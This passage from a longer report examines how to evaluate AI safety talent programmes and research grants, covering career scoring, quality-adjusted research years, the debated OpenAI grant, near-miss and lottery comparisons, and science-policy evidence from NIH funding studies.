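Marginal effects are also hard to estimate. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that the movement's methods for assessing charities rest on an assumption about the size of benefits that is false in many contexts. Thresholds are one problem. If a laboratory can open only once it has raised $10 million, most $1 million grants will turn out either to decide whether it opens or to make no difference. Before giving, a funder has to use probabilities.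 A grant with a 20% chance of being decisive for a project worth 100 has an expected value of 20, whatever the funder's Shapley value.

The reply is right about the next grant, but Shapley values still help funders report results afterwards without counting them twice. Funders still planning a joint project can avoid both problems by comparing its total cost with its total result before any of them commits.

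### Future Academy's career score

An evaluator needs a common unit to compare a fellowship with a conference or a prize. Future Academy, a six-month programme that introduced students and young professionals to effective altruism and to global risks including AI, scored fellows' careers. Staff rated each fellow's expected contribution before and after the programme, mostly as 0, 1, 2 or 10, and multiplied the change by the share they thought the programme had caused. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* gives the example of a fellow who rises from 2 to 10, with 10% of the change attributed to the programme, for a score of (10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8.

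The fellows' ratings rose from a total of 28 to 79. Impact Academy multiplied each fellow's increase by the programme's share of the credit, which gave a total score of 22.8. The programme cost $229,726, or about $10,000 a point. About four fellows accounted for most of the score, so the result depends heavily on the shares staff chose for them. The only options were 0, 10%, 50% and 100%. Suppose that these four fellows each rose from 1 to 10 and staff credited the programme with half of each increase. They would contribute 18 of the 22.8 points. If staff had chosen 10% instead, the total would fall to 8.4 and the cost would rise to about $27,000 a point. The choice rested on the fellows' own estimates and the staff's judgement, and neither group could observe what would have happened without the programme.

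Impact Academy also surveyed its 30 best rejected applicants, which few programmes do, and 14 replied. Staff rated their careers more quickly than the fellows' and scaled the total up to a group of 21, which gave 46.5, about 40% below the fellows' 79. But the 79 covers 25 people, including four who dropped out, and the individual ratings that staff describe add up to 43.5 after scaling, not 46.5. With both corrections, the rejected applicants scored about a third less per person than the fellows, which would be a gap of about 27 points for a group of 25.

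That is close to the 22.8 points the programme claimed, but the agreement is weak evidence. If one more of the 14 had earned a 10, the gap would have shrunk by about 17 points. The rejected applicants may also have started from a lower level, since staff had not rated them before the programme. The two groups were closer together in their own reports, with 92% of the fellows and 71% of the rejected applicants saying they had changed their careers in ways that would do more good. Impact Academy acknowledged that this weakened its case and warned that its conclusions could change within six months.

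### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) uses the second unit, the quality-adjusted research year. This is one year of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). Work that differs from this standard counts for more or less. The evaluator adds up each participant's expected work over 60 years, with and without the programme, and takes the difference.

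For example, suppose a $100,000 programme gives each of 100 scientists a 1% chance of moving permanently from irrelevant work to adversarial robustness. Before discounting, the expected gain is 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 extra years per scientist. That is 60 years for the whole programme, or 600 per $1 million.

The Center for AI Safety applied this method to three of its own programmes. One was a prize competition for detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI model. The others were a workshop and a social event at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The table shows the estimate per $1 million after each group of assumptions.

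| Assumptions added | Prize ($65,000) | Workshop ($110,000) | Social event ($5,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 1,800 | 3,100 | 34,000 |
| Weight given to each type of researcher | 690 | 6,500 | 77,000 |
| Relevance of their research | 5,500 | 47,000 | 394,000 |
| Productivity, leaving the field and discounting | 390 | 3,300 | 29,000 |

The social event appears 74 times as cost-effective as the prize. Most of the gap comes from the first row, where the event is about 19 times better because it cost about $15 per participant and the prize about $300. The second row widens the gap about sixfold because the model counts a professor as ten scientists and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one, and the prize attracted many more engineers. These weights also account for most of the gap between the workshop and the prize.

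The last two rows change all three estimates by similar amounts, so they matter more for comparing these programmes with other uses of money than with each other. The adjustments for productivity, people leaving the field, and time cut each estimate to about a fourteenth, mainly because the model discounts research by 20% for each year of delay. The Center for AI Safety defended this rate by arguing that early work attracts more people to a young field, but acknowledged that others think the most useful research must wait for more advanced AI models.

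The weakest assumption is how much the programmes changed what people worked on. For most prize entrants, the model assumes the prize raised the average relevance of their later research from 5.05 to 5.15. All of the prize's long-term benefit depends on that 2% rise, an estimate based on practitioners' beliefs. The Center for AI Safety called this "not a robust method" and noted that two plausible views of relevance could change the results more than a thousandfold.

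The figure for the social event needs particular care, partly because organisers only roughly estimated how many people stayed for more than five minutes. At $15 each, the budget covered about 350 people, so the 150 research years credited to the event work out to about 0.4 per person. The figure of 29,000 also can't guide a $1 million grant, which would have to pay for 192 such events, each with an equally good crowd of new people. The Center for AI Safety recognised that socials scale poorly and did not recommend dropping the other programmes. It described its inputs as "first-pass guesses". The model is most useful for finding out which guesses matter. An evaluator could check one of them, the shift in research topics, by comparing participants' later papers with those of similar researchers who did not attend.

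### Grants that may do harm

The low estimates so far are all above zero, but a grant can also make things worse. If a grant has an equal chance of being worth 10 or −8, its expected value is 1. An evaluator who assumes the bad outcome only wastes the money, and so counts it as 0, will estimate the expected value at 5.

An evaluator can use the same method for the disagreement over whether fellows do good by joining companies that build the most powerful models. Suppose a third of the fellowship's 6.8 added years of work are spent at these companies. The total stays at 6.8 if a year there does as much good as a year elsewhere, falls to 2.3 if it does as much harm as a year elsewhere does good, and falls to 0 if it does twice that much harm. Reporting all three figures shows readers how much the result depends on this disagreement.

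The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the 2017 grant of $30 million over three years from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, oversee its safety and governance work with one other member, and encourage alignment research. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI came early, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

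Critics say the $30 million grant to OpenAI helped speed up a dangerous race. They point to the money and the endorsement, which may have encouraged people worried about AI risk to take jobs at OpenAI, where some of them made its models more capable. Defenders think a seat on the board was worth far more than $30 million.

Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, rejected the claim about speed in comments on the EA Forum. He thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round before 2019 and set up its for-profit company sooner, though its other early donors might have given more instead. He saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start. Moskovitz has an obvious stake, but he had looked back at messages from 2016 and discussed the question with Karnofsky.

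Moskovitz's argument is about funding displacement. If he is right, OpenAI would have had similar money without the grant, so the money did little good or harm. That leaves the effects of the board seat and the endorsement, which are harder to estimate. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had made room for safety concerns among OpenAI's leaders, but he conceded that it is hard to establish what any one board member changed, and he was unsure what he could legally share.

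Whether the grant did more good than harm depends heavily on how much it sped up AI progress. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the grant made OpenAI devote 5% more effort to safety, that each 1% is worth 1 unit, and that speeding up AI progress by 1% does 10 units of harm. If the grant sped up progress by 0.1%, its net value is 5 − 1 = 4. If it sped up progress by 1%, its net value is 5 − 10 = −5. The net value is zero at 0.5%, and nobody can measure the grant's effect on AI progress precisely enough to tell whether it was above or below that. Karnofsky later said he considered the grant neither one of Open Philanthropy's better ones nor one of its worse ones.

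Open Philanthropy could still have made the dispute easier to settle. It said it would review the grant informally each year and in more depth after three years, but it does not appear to have published those reviews. Its three main follow-up questions were whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities or its own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading research group, and how far the two organisations agreed about risk. None was about whether the grant had sped up AI development. An outside reviewer would also have helped, because the people involved were unusually close. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

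## Judging fellowships and courses against applicants who were turned down

Fellowships and courses are easier to evaluate than a grant like the one to OpenAI, because each intake leaves a list of rejected applicants, some of them nearly as strong as those accepted. If an evaluator looks up both groups a year or two later, the rejected applicants give some idea of what the accepted ones would have done without the programme.

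AI safety programmes have hardly ever compared their participants with the applicants they turned down. When Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes in 2026, none had published a comparison group, although all of them score applicants and reject most. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, one gave the full cost per outcome, and none had announced before an intake began what it would count as success. Such programmes had received at least $70 million by then.

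Some of the most impressive figures come with the least explanation. LASR Labs, a research fellowship, reports, but only in recruitment posts, that 90% of its graduates went on to work in AI safety or security. BlueDot reports that 25% of its graduates reach "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define those roles or say how many graduates it counted. Kairos, which runs several talent programmes, raised $50 million on the basis of what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people.

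The audit prompted ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps, to publish an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good reports its response rate and full cost per outcome, and its staff chose their outcome measures before surveying graduates. They have no comparison group yet but aim to add one for the next cohort. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied that MATS was working on its own updated analysis, which it does not appear to have published. For now, most of the evidence comes from graduates' own accounts and from tracking their careers.

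### Asking the graduates

In 2024 MATS surveyed graduates of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. Readers can work out the possible range for all graduates only because MATS published the response rate. It implies about 157 graduates, so about 85 did not reply. The true share would be 36% if none of those 85 was doing alignment research, and 90% if all of them were.

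MATS also asked whether respondents' publications would have happened without the programme, and again 78% said theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have. Suppose "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" means 75%, and that the other publications would have appeared anyway. MATS would then be responsible for about 16% of the publications if all of the 78% answered "possibly", and about 59% if they all answered "probably". MATS reported the two answers together, so outsiders can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

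In the same survey, about 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people rather than how much it helps them. That is plausible, but people would also work unpaid if they expected the fellowship to help them a great deal, so the 30% figure is consistent with both explanations.

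Funders use surveys too. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a member of Coefficient's staff uses the team's surveys and many conversations to argue that past programmes had large and predictable effects on people who now work in AI safety. Surveys of people now in the field miss those who took the same courses and went elsewhere. Kidd mentioned that Coefficient has also examined MATS in detail several times, but it has not published the results.

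Graduates are more reliable when they describe a specific event they took part in. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, told MATS that Apollo would not exist without it. However, the organisers of AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme now held online, list two of Apollo's founders among their alumni. Apollo may have needed both programmes, so neither should get all the credit.

### Tracking careers

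An evaluator can get around low response rates by looking people up. AI Safety Camp paid Arb Research, a consultancy, to do this for 101 participants in three online camps. Arb found 21 people who first published on AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp projects. It then excluded those who had already done research in AI or a related field, because they might have moved into safety anyway. That left 8 people whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

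Arb also ran a survey, in which 4 of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal to their move into alignment research. If no one who didn't reply would have agreed, that is 4 of 249 participants. Arb settled on a range of 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence, and combined it with a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 per 100 participants to get a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. The table applies the same budgets to each of the three counts.

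| Who counts as a new researcher | Share | Cost each at $60,000 | Cost each at $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI safety publication came after the camp | 21 of 101 | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| As above, with no earlier research in AI or related fields | 8 of 101 | $7,600 | $37,900 |
| Called the camp pivotal in the survey | 4 of 249 | $37,000 | $187,000 |

The cost differs 65-fold between the corners of the table, mostly because of the choice of count. Going from 21 people to 8 requires judging who would have entered the field anyway, and that judgement could be wrong in both directions. Some of the newcomers might have entered without the camp, and some of the experienced researchers may have switched to safety only because of it. Even if Arb judged all of them correctly, 8 out of 101 is a small number, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 15%. Arb also had close ties to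 the camp, since both its directors had attended it and one was among the respondents who called it pivotal.

The cost per new researcher also excludes the cost of supporting that researcher afterwards. Arb estimated from one fund's grant records that supporting an AI safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year. If the funder that paid $30,000 to create a new researcher then supports them for three years, the camp accounts for a ninth of the total. The camp is a much better deal for funders if a university or a company pays those later costs.

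BlueDot Impact tracked the careers of the 342 people it offered places on its 2022 alignment course, which cost about £440 per student. It estimated that 18 of them, or 5%, were already working on AI safety, then searched online for what the same people were doing later. Comparing the two shows how many moved into the field, but Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety courses, wrote in 2024 that students come because they are already interested, so a course can never find out which steps they took because of it.

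BlueDot could have learned something about that from the 108 applicants it turned away. They had also sent in CVs and career plans, and staff could have looked them up in the same way. The comparison might well have favoured the course. The whole course cost about £150,000, so if it brought in just ten people who would otherwise have done something else, it cost about £15,000 for each of them.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

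Accepted applicants usually do better than rejected ones even if the programme teaches them nothing, because the programme chose the stronger candidates. Comparing all accepted applicants with all rejected ones would count this selection effect as part of the programme's success. An evaluator can reduce it by comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with near-misses, whose scores fell just below the acceptance line. Researchers have used near-misses this way to study early-career scientists and start-up accelerators.

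The more exact version is regression discontinuity, which estimates a programme's effect from the jump in outcomes at the cutoff score. In its simplest form the evaluator fits this equation:

Yᵢ = α + τDᵢ + β(Sᵢ − c) + γDᵢ(Sᵢ − c) + εᵢ

Here *Yᵢ* is 1 if applicant *i* works full time in AI safety eighteen months after the decision and 0 otherwise. *Sᵢ* is the applicant's score, *c* is the cutoff, and *Dᵢ* is 1 if the score is at or above the cutoff and 0 if it is below. The term α is the expected outcome just below the cutoff, β is the slope below it, and β + γ is the slope above it. The error term εᵢ covers everything else that affects a career. The evaluator wants to estimate τ, the size of the jump at the cutoff.

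Suppose a fellowship accepts applicants who score at least 70. Eighteen months later, 52% of those who scored 70 have AI safety jobs, compared with 40% of those who scored just under 70, so the fellowship's effect τ is 12 percentage points. On both sides of the cutoff, the share with such jobs rises by 2 percentage points for each extra point of score. If accepted applicants scored 75 on average and rejected ones 60, then 62% of the accepted and 20% of the rejected have such jobs. Simply comparing the two groups would put the effect at 42 percentage points, 30 of which come from the difference in scores.

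Some people will turn down a place, and others will get in late from the waiting list. If 85% of applicants just above the line take part and 10% of those just below it do, crossing the line raises participation by 75 percentage points. The evaluator divides the jump in jobs by the jump in participation. A jump of 12 points in jobs, divided by 0.75, gives an effect of 16 points for the people whose participation depended on which side of the line they fell.

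Most programmes already hold the scores, decisions and attendance records, and an evaluator can find most of the applicants' jobs and papers online without a survey. Whoever classifies the careers shouldn't know who got in. The evaluator should also publish the definitions and planned analysis before looking at any outcomes, because otherwise a programme could run the study in private and release it only if the result was good.

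People sent in their applications to get a place, and studying their later careers is a different use of the data, which raises the question of consent. Thomas-Walters recommends that programmes either go back to past applicants for consent or document a legitimate-interests assessment, the step in data-protection law that weighs an organisation's reason for using personal data against people's privacy. The analyst should work without names and report no individual's results. For future intakes, a consent checkbox on the application form would be enough.

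The method assumes that applicants just above and just below the acceptance cutoff are alike. Limited evidence from AI safety gives this some support. In one exercise, a senior researcher compared, in retrospect, the early promise of 60 junior researchers with a later assessment. Ratings typically changed by more than a point on a ten-point scale, and the two who did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If judgements of promise are this uncertain, a gap of a point or two out of 100 between applicants probably means little.

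Reviewers can spoil the comparison by raising the score of an applicant they like to get them above the cutoff. This is a particular risk when a programme admits everyone above a fixed standard instead of a fixed number of people, as ML4Good sometimes does, because reviewers know the cutoff in advance. An evaluator can check whether unusually many scores are just above the cutoff.

Rejected applicants may also join another programme. In the largest public collection of fellowship careers, which covers 647 people from nine programmes, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. If many applicants who were narrowly rejected also join other programmes, comparing them with fellows shows how much better one fellowship is than the next option. This helps a funder decide whether to renew that fellowship, but it underestimates the value of fellowships in general.

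### How many people a comparison needs

The main practical obstacle is size. Suppose half of the near-misses have AI safety jobs after eighteen months, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65% at the usual 5% significance level. For a simple comparison of two equally large groups, the number needed in each is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

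With *p*₁ = 0.50 and *p*₂ = 0.65, this is 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or about 170 people per group. Detecting a rise to only 55% would take about 1,560 per group. Regression discontinuity needs even more people, because acceptance and scores go up together and the model has to separate their effects. If scores are spread evenly around the cutoff, it needs about four times as many, or 680 per group for the rise to 65%.

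MATS made about 120 offers for its summer 2026 programme, while ARENA takes 30 people per intake and LASR Labs 12 to 16, so none of them could make this comparison with a single intake. They could combine several years of data or pool data with other programmes, although pooling would show only the average effect, not which programme worked best. ML4Good may be able to make the comparison with its own applicants from one year. It interviews about 40 people for each bootcamp, accepts about 20 and runs about 12 bootcamps a year, which gives about 240 accepted applicants and 240 rejected ones.

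A smaller study can still be useful if readers don't mistake an uncertain result for a failure. Suppose 39 of 60 fellows have jobs in the field, compared with 30 of 60 near-misses. The difference is 15 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 32, so the result is not statistically significant. It would be wrong to conclude that the fellowship doesn't work, because the best estimate of its effect is still 15 points. A funder who had been hoping for 40 points has also learned that the effect is probably smaller than that.

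### Assigning places at random

A lottery makes the two groups alike on average without any assumption about scores. The Evaluation Task Force, a UK government unit, runs a five-day course that prepares civil service analysts to teach evaluation methods to their colleagues. The unit's *Evaluation Academy* (2025) describes a trial that used a lottery to assign places on the course. There were 118 eligible people and only 63 places. After surveying everyone, the unit assigned people at random within each department, 63 to attend in July 2025 and the other 55 to wait until November.

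The Task Force surveyed both groups again after the July course and got answers from 114 people. Confidence in teaching evaluation was 0.84 points higher on a five-point scale in the group offered the July course, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 1.08. That group could also name about eight more people across government they would feel comfortable asking for advice, having started with about seven or eight. On a test of evaluation knowledge, it scored only 3 percentage points higher, with an interval of −1 to 7. Seven people offered the July course never attended, but the Task Force rightly kept them in the analysis, since leaving them out could have made the groups different again.

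The random assignment makes it very likely that the course caused these changes. It's less clear how much they matter. Confidence and contacts were self-reported, and people who have just spent five days with other evaluators will naturally feel able to call more of them. The course group also took the survey under exam conditions on the last day, while the others filled it in online. Nobody measured whether participants went on to teach well, and the waiting list limits how long such outcomes can be compared, because the comparison ends once the second group takes the course.

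An AI safety fellowship with a waiting list of a few months would have the same problem. Kidd thinks MATS's most important results, such as new organisations and senior appointments, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear after the programme. A lottery that didn't offer the losers a later place would allow a longer comparison. For example, a fellowship with 60 places could let mentors fill 40 as usual, ask them to name 40 more people they would be equally happy to take, and draw lots for the last 20. The fellowship would need nine intakes to reach 180 people per group, but nine programmes of this kind could do so together in one round.

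Some people find a lottery unfair to applicants at an important point in their careers. One suggestion in the comments on the audit was to tell applicants about the lottery beforehand and give the losers a certificate saying they had reached the final draw. That seems reasonable when reviewers can't tell the finalists apart, since any other way of choosing among them would also be partly luck.

### Objections from the programmes

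Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for AI safety programmes, including ML4Good's, objected that a bootcamp of 15 is mostly for the three best people, who often go on to do more good than the other 12 combined. Near-miss studies compare the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth, so they don't measure the programme's effect on those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make its biggest difference for applicants near the cutoff.

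That reply works only if the programme's influence on people falls as quickly as their importance rises. Suppose a typical fellow's career is worth 1 and the programme raises the chance of it by 15 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.15. If an exceptional fellow's career is worth 100, raising the chance by 1 percentage point is worth 1, nearly seven times as much. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* thought that even very able researchers might differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more. If that is anywhere near right, an evaluator should study the few most successful graduates one at a time, and process tracing is better suited to that.

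A near-miss study is still the right way to decide whether a programme should grow. The same commenter put the cost of adding one person to a MATS cohort at $20,000 to $25,000. With the invented effect of 12 percentage points, each additional person in the field eighteen months later would cost between $167,000 and $208,000. That excludes the time of the mentors, whom MATS doesn't pay.

Kidd made the different point that MATS mainly tries to get people into AI safety sooner. In its 2024 survey, 10% of graduates credited MATS with speeding up a publication by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months. An evaluator can test whether fellows enter the field sooner by recording when each applicant first gets a job in it. Suppose that 60% of both fellows and near-misses have such jobs after three years, but the fellows who have them started eight months earlier on average. An evaluator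 who checked only at three years would find no effect, although the programme had added 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 months of work per fellow. Checking only at eighteen months might lead them to mistake the earlier starts for careers that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

Another obstacle is that mentors choose their own fellows. MATS had 63 scholars and 20 mentors in its winter 2023–24 programme. Kidd describes the mentors as volunteers and MATS's main clients, who want to work only with the best. This is a good reason not to impose a lottery on them. Their separate choices also complicate regression discontinuity, because 20 people with different tastes don't produce one score with one cutoff. But if mentors rank their applicants, an evaluator can compare the last person each mentor took with the first one they passed over. A programme of this size would give 20 pairs without changing anyone's choice.

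The last objection is that there isn't time. Kidd argued that choosing even slightly worse fellows for the sake of an experiment could do harm when every cohort matters. That argument applies to lotteries but not to studies of past applicants. Another commenter thought that programmes at this stage should assume they work, and hire a good manager to improve them. The manager would still need a way to measure improvement, and a placement rate can rise just because more strong people apply.

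### Asking employers about replacement

Even a perfect near-miss study can overstate how much a programme adds to the field, because fellows and near-misses may compete for the same jobs. For example, ten fellows and ten near-misses might apply for ten jobs in AI safety. Without the fellowship, each group would get five. With it, the fellows get seven and the near-misses three. The study would show the fellows ahead by four jobs, but ten people would be working in AI safety either way. The field gains only if the two extra fellows are better than the two near-misses they displaced.

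This is a realistic worry because employers use fellowships to choose between candidates. The 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 put most weight on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a researcher they trust, and a fellowship supplies both. A fellow may therefore get a job over an equally good applicant whom the fellowship narrowly rejected. Employers do benefit from the screening, which saves them time and may prevent bad hires, but this benefit is separate from the value of an additional researcher. To estimate it, an evaluator can ask what employers would otherwise have spent on screening.

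The best time to ask an employer about its second choice is just after it hires someone. Thomas-Walters found that, among the organisations in or near the audit, only the careers adviser 80,000 Hours came close to doing this. It reported 15 placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired. How long vacancies stay open and how often employers readvertise them would also help show whether candidates are scarce.

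The MATS interviews suggest that how much an extra candidate adds depends on seniority. Many able junior researchers want to join AI safety organisations, but there are too few senior people to supervise them, so employers prefer candidates who need little help. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's talent shortages, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. An extra junior candidate may therefore add little at many organisations, while an extra mentor could allow them to take on several juniors. Some experienced professionals from other fields are trying to enter AI safety, including 18 interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, but experience elsewhere does not by itself qualify someone to supervise safety research.

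AI is changing these values further. Employers told MATS that experienced engineers get much more out of AI tools than beginners, who often accept bad code without noticing. They expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out other people's plans and more people who can choose research directions and direct AI systems. Most of the technical organisations also expected people who find new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. These are forecasts from a small group, and MATS has an interest in the subject, but they come from people who do the hiring.

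A funder who values every placement at five years of work, as in the invented $600,000 fellowship, may therefore be overestimating the benefit. If a junior job is worth half as much after two years because AI does most of its tasks, the five years are worth only 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5 years at the original value. The work of a graduate who learns to supervise others could be worth more than the original five years. Evaluators should record what kind of work each fellow and each narrowly rejected applicant is doing, and check again after three years whether they are leading projects or training others.

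## Judging research grants with methods from science policy

Research funders also keep lists of rejected applicants, which economists and sociologists have used to study what grants do, mostly in medicine. These researchers can compare the later papers, citations and income of thousands of funded and rejected scientists, but they can seldom see whether anyone used the research, which is what an AI safety funder most wants to know.

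### What an evaluator can count

| Measure | When it usually appears | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Months in AI, where researchers post drafts online; often years in medicine | The team might have written them with other money, and several funders may count the same paper |
| Citations | Two to five years after publication | They follow fashion, and people also cite work they think is wrong |
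| Later funding | One to eight years after the grant | Other funders may be responding to the first grant and not to the work |
| Use by AI companies | Months to more than a decade | Companies keep much of it private, and a mention in a report doesn't prove use |
| Use by regulators | Usually years | Officials may cite research to support a decision they have already made |

Later funding can be a slow signal of a grant's success. Michelson (2022), in *Association of publication record and independent NIH funding*, followed 6,744 scientists who held career development awards from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Of these, 3,943 later won a major research grant of their own, after a median wait of 5.6 years.

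Citations can reflect a laboratory's strength rather than the effect of its funding. According to *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, laboratories with more NIH money publish more papers, but the papers are no better cited on average. A laboratory's best paper does tend to be better cited if the laboratory has more money, but this is true even of money that arrived after the paper was published, which can't have improved it. The likelier explanation is that strong laboratories attract more money. An AI safety evaluator can check whether a grantee's citations were already rising before the grant.

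### How much a grant adds

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used a regression discontinuity design to compare scientists on either side of the NIH funding cutoff, based on applications from 1980 to 2000. They found that a grant of about $1.7 million led to only about one extra paper over the next five years, a 7% increase.

Many of the rejected applicants found other money, so this result doesn't mean that $1.7 million buys one paper. The study measured the effect of winning this particular grant, which is smaller than the effect of having $1.7 million to spend. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) gives an idea of how much smaller. It compares 561 junior scientists who narrowly won NIH grants with 623 who narrowly lost, all of whom applied between 1990 and 2005. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years, but in that time the winners received only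 $0.29 million more from the NIH than the losers did. In the next five years there was no clear difference. Either the losers won other NIH grants or the winners sought fewer.

If the same proportion held in Jacob and Lefgren's sample, the extra paper came from roughly $380,000 of extra money. This estimate is rough because the two samples differ, but it shows how useful research money can look almost useless when rejected applicants find money elsewhere. AI safety has far fewer funders than American medicine, so its rejected applicants may find it harder to replace a lost grant. A funder can check this by asking applicants who narrowly missed funding what they raised over the next two years.

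Some researchers drop rejected applicants who found funding elsewhere from their data. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) studied applicants for early-career awards from the UK's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016. The council turned down 451 people at the final stage. The study excluded 45 of them because they had won a similar award elsewhere. This gives a cleaner comparison between having an award and having none. But a funder that wants to know what its own decision changed needs to keep them in, because they show that at least a tenth of the rejected finalists found another backer.

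The main analysis covered 408 winners and 406 others, weighted so that the two groups were alike in age, earlier publications, earlier income and other recorded traits. The winners later raised more research money but had no more papers or citations. Women who won were cited more than women who lost, while men showed no such gain. Stavropoulou and Viney suggest that protected time and support during maternity leave may explain the difference. But the citation estimates for women and men are only about 1.7 standard errors apart, so the difference could also be due to chance.

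### When a grant works as a credential

The Matthew effect is sociologists' term for early success attracting more success, whatever the quality of the later work. In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt looked for it among Dutch researchers who had applied for a grant soon after their PhDs. Over the next eight years, those just above the funding line collected more than twice as much research money as those just below it. Bol reported in *Inequality in science funding* (2018) that the narrow winners were also 50% more likely to be professors by the start of 2018.

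Bol and colleagues found no evidence that winners received more later funding because they did better work with the first grant. Part of the gap arose because losers applied for less funding afterwards. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of ways to fund science, adds that winners have more resources to put into new applications.

A later replication, covering 109,624 applications to fourteen programmes at six funders in Europe and North America, found a much smaller effect. Among all early-career applicants, 26% of the winners later won a larger grant, compared with 15% of the losers. Near the funding line the figures were 20% and 18%, so most of the 11-point gap came from differences between the applicants. The remaining two points could be due to chance. A statistical model of the whole group again suggested persistence as an explanation. An average applicant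 who had won had a 36% chance of applying again within five years, compared with 29% for one who had lost, and reviewers didn't score previous winners any higher.

An AI safety funder that treats a grantee's later fundraising as proof of good work may therefore be measuring the effect of its own endorsement or the grantee's confidence. The same evidence suggests that inviting promising applicants who narrowly missed funding to reapply is worth trying, since it takes little effort.

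The NIH study of junior scientists also found that narrowly missing a grant raised the chance of leaving the NIH system for good by about 12.6 percentage points. But among the papers that the remaining losers published in the first five years, 16.1% were in the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. Wang and colleagues concluded that failure seems to improve those who persevere.

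Selection could produce the same pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people narrowly win and 100 narrowly lose. In each group, half are strong researchers with a hit rate of 20% for their papers, and the other half have a hit rate of 10%. All the winners continue, so their average is 15%. Among the losers, all 50 strong researchers continue but only 20 of the others do, so the average for those 70 is 17%. The remaining losers have a higher hit rate than the winners, even though losing didn't improve anyone's work.

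Wang and colleagues knew about this problem, so they removed weak performers from the winning group until the same share of people remained on both sides. The losers still did better. The replication found a similar gap, but its simulation showed that removing weak winners may not be enough. Among everyone near the funding line in the replication, including people who never applied again, the two groups' later papers were about equally well cited. That makes selection the better explanation. A study of AI safety organisations that survived an early rejection would have the same problem if it ignored those that closed.

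### Funding people for longer

Most of these studies compare a grant with no grant, but a funder also has to decide what kind of grant to make. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American philanthropy, supports scientists for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. NIH grants have shorter review cycles, fixed deliverables and renewal rules that punish failure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared Howard Hughes investigators with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH money. It weighted the groups to make them alike and compared how each changed over time.

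The final version of the study compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with 393 other scientists. The programme increased the investigators' output of papers by an estimated 39%, and their output of papers among the most cited 1% by an estimated 96%. The investigators also moved into new topics more often.

Patience may not be the only reason, since the appointment also brings prestige and a generous budget. The institute may also be good at spotting people who are about to do their best work, and weighting on past achievements can't fully correct for that. Still, the result should worry a funder who makes the second half of a research grant conditional on milestones, because a failed experiment in the first year may lead a team to a better idea. For exploratory work, it seems wiser to base milestones on whether the team ran a decisive test, and to let it miss one or two before ending the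 funding.

### From public research to private use

To find out whether anyone used the research, an evaluator has to look beyond the grantee. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) linked NIH grants to the papers they supported, and those papers to the patents that cited them, for the years 1980 to 2012. They didn't decide in advance how long a grant should take to lead to a patent or which disease the patent should concern.

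More money may go to areas that are already promising, and those areas would produce more patents even if the money had no effect. To separate the two, the study used a quirk in the NIH's rules. A panel of specialists in a subject such as cell signalling ranks all the applications in that subject, whichever disease they concern. The cancer institute then funds its applications in order of their rank within their panels. Two research areas with equally good applications can therefore receive different amounts, depending on which other applications they compete with. The study compared patenting in areas that had received extra money in this way with patenting in similar areas that hadn't.

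Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to about 2.3 more patents by private companies, or one for every two to three grants. They counted all private patents in related work, including those that didn't cite NIH research, so the figure is net of any patents lost because public money replaced companies' own research.

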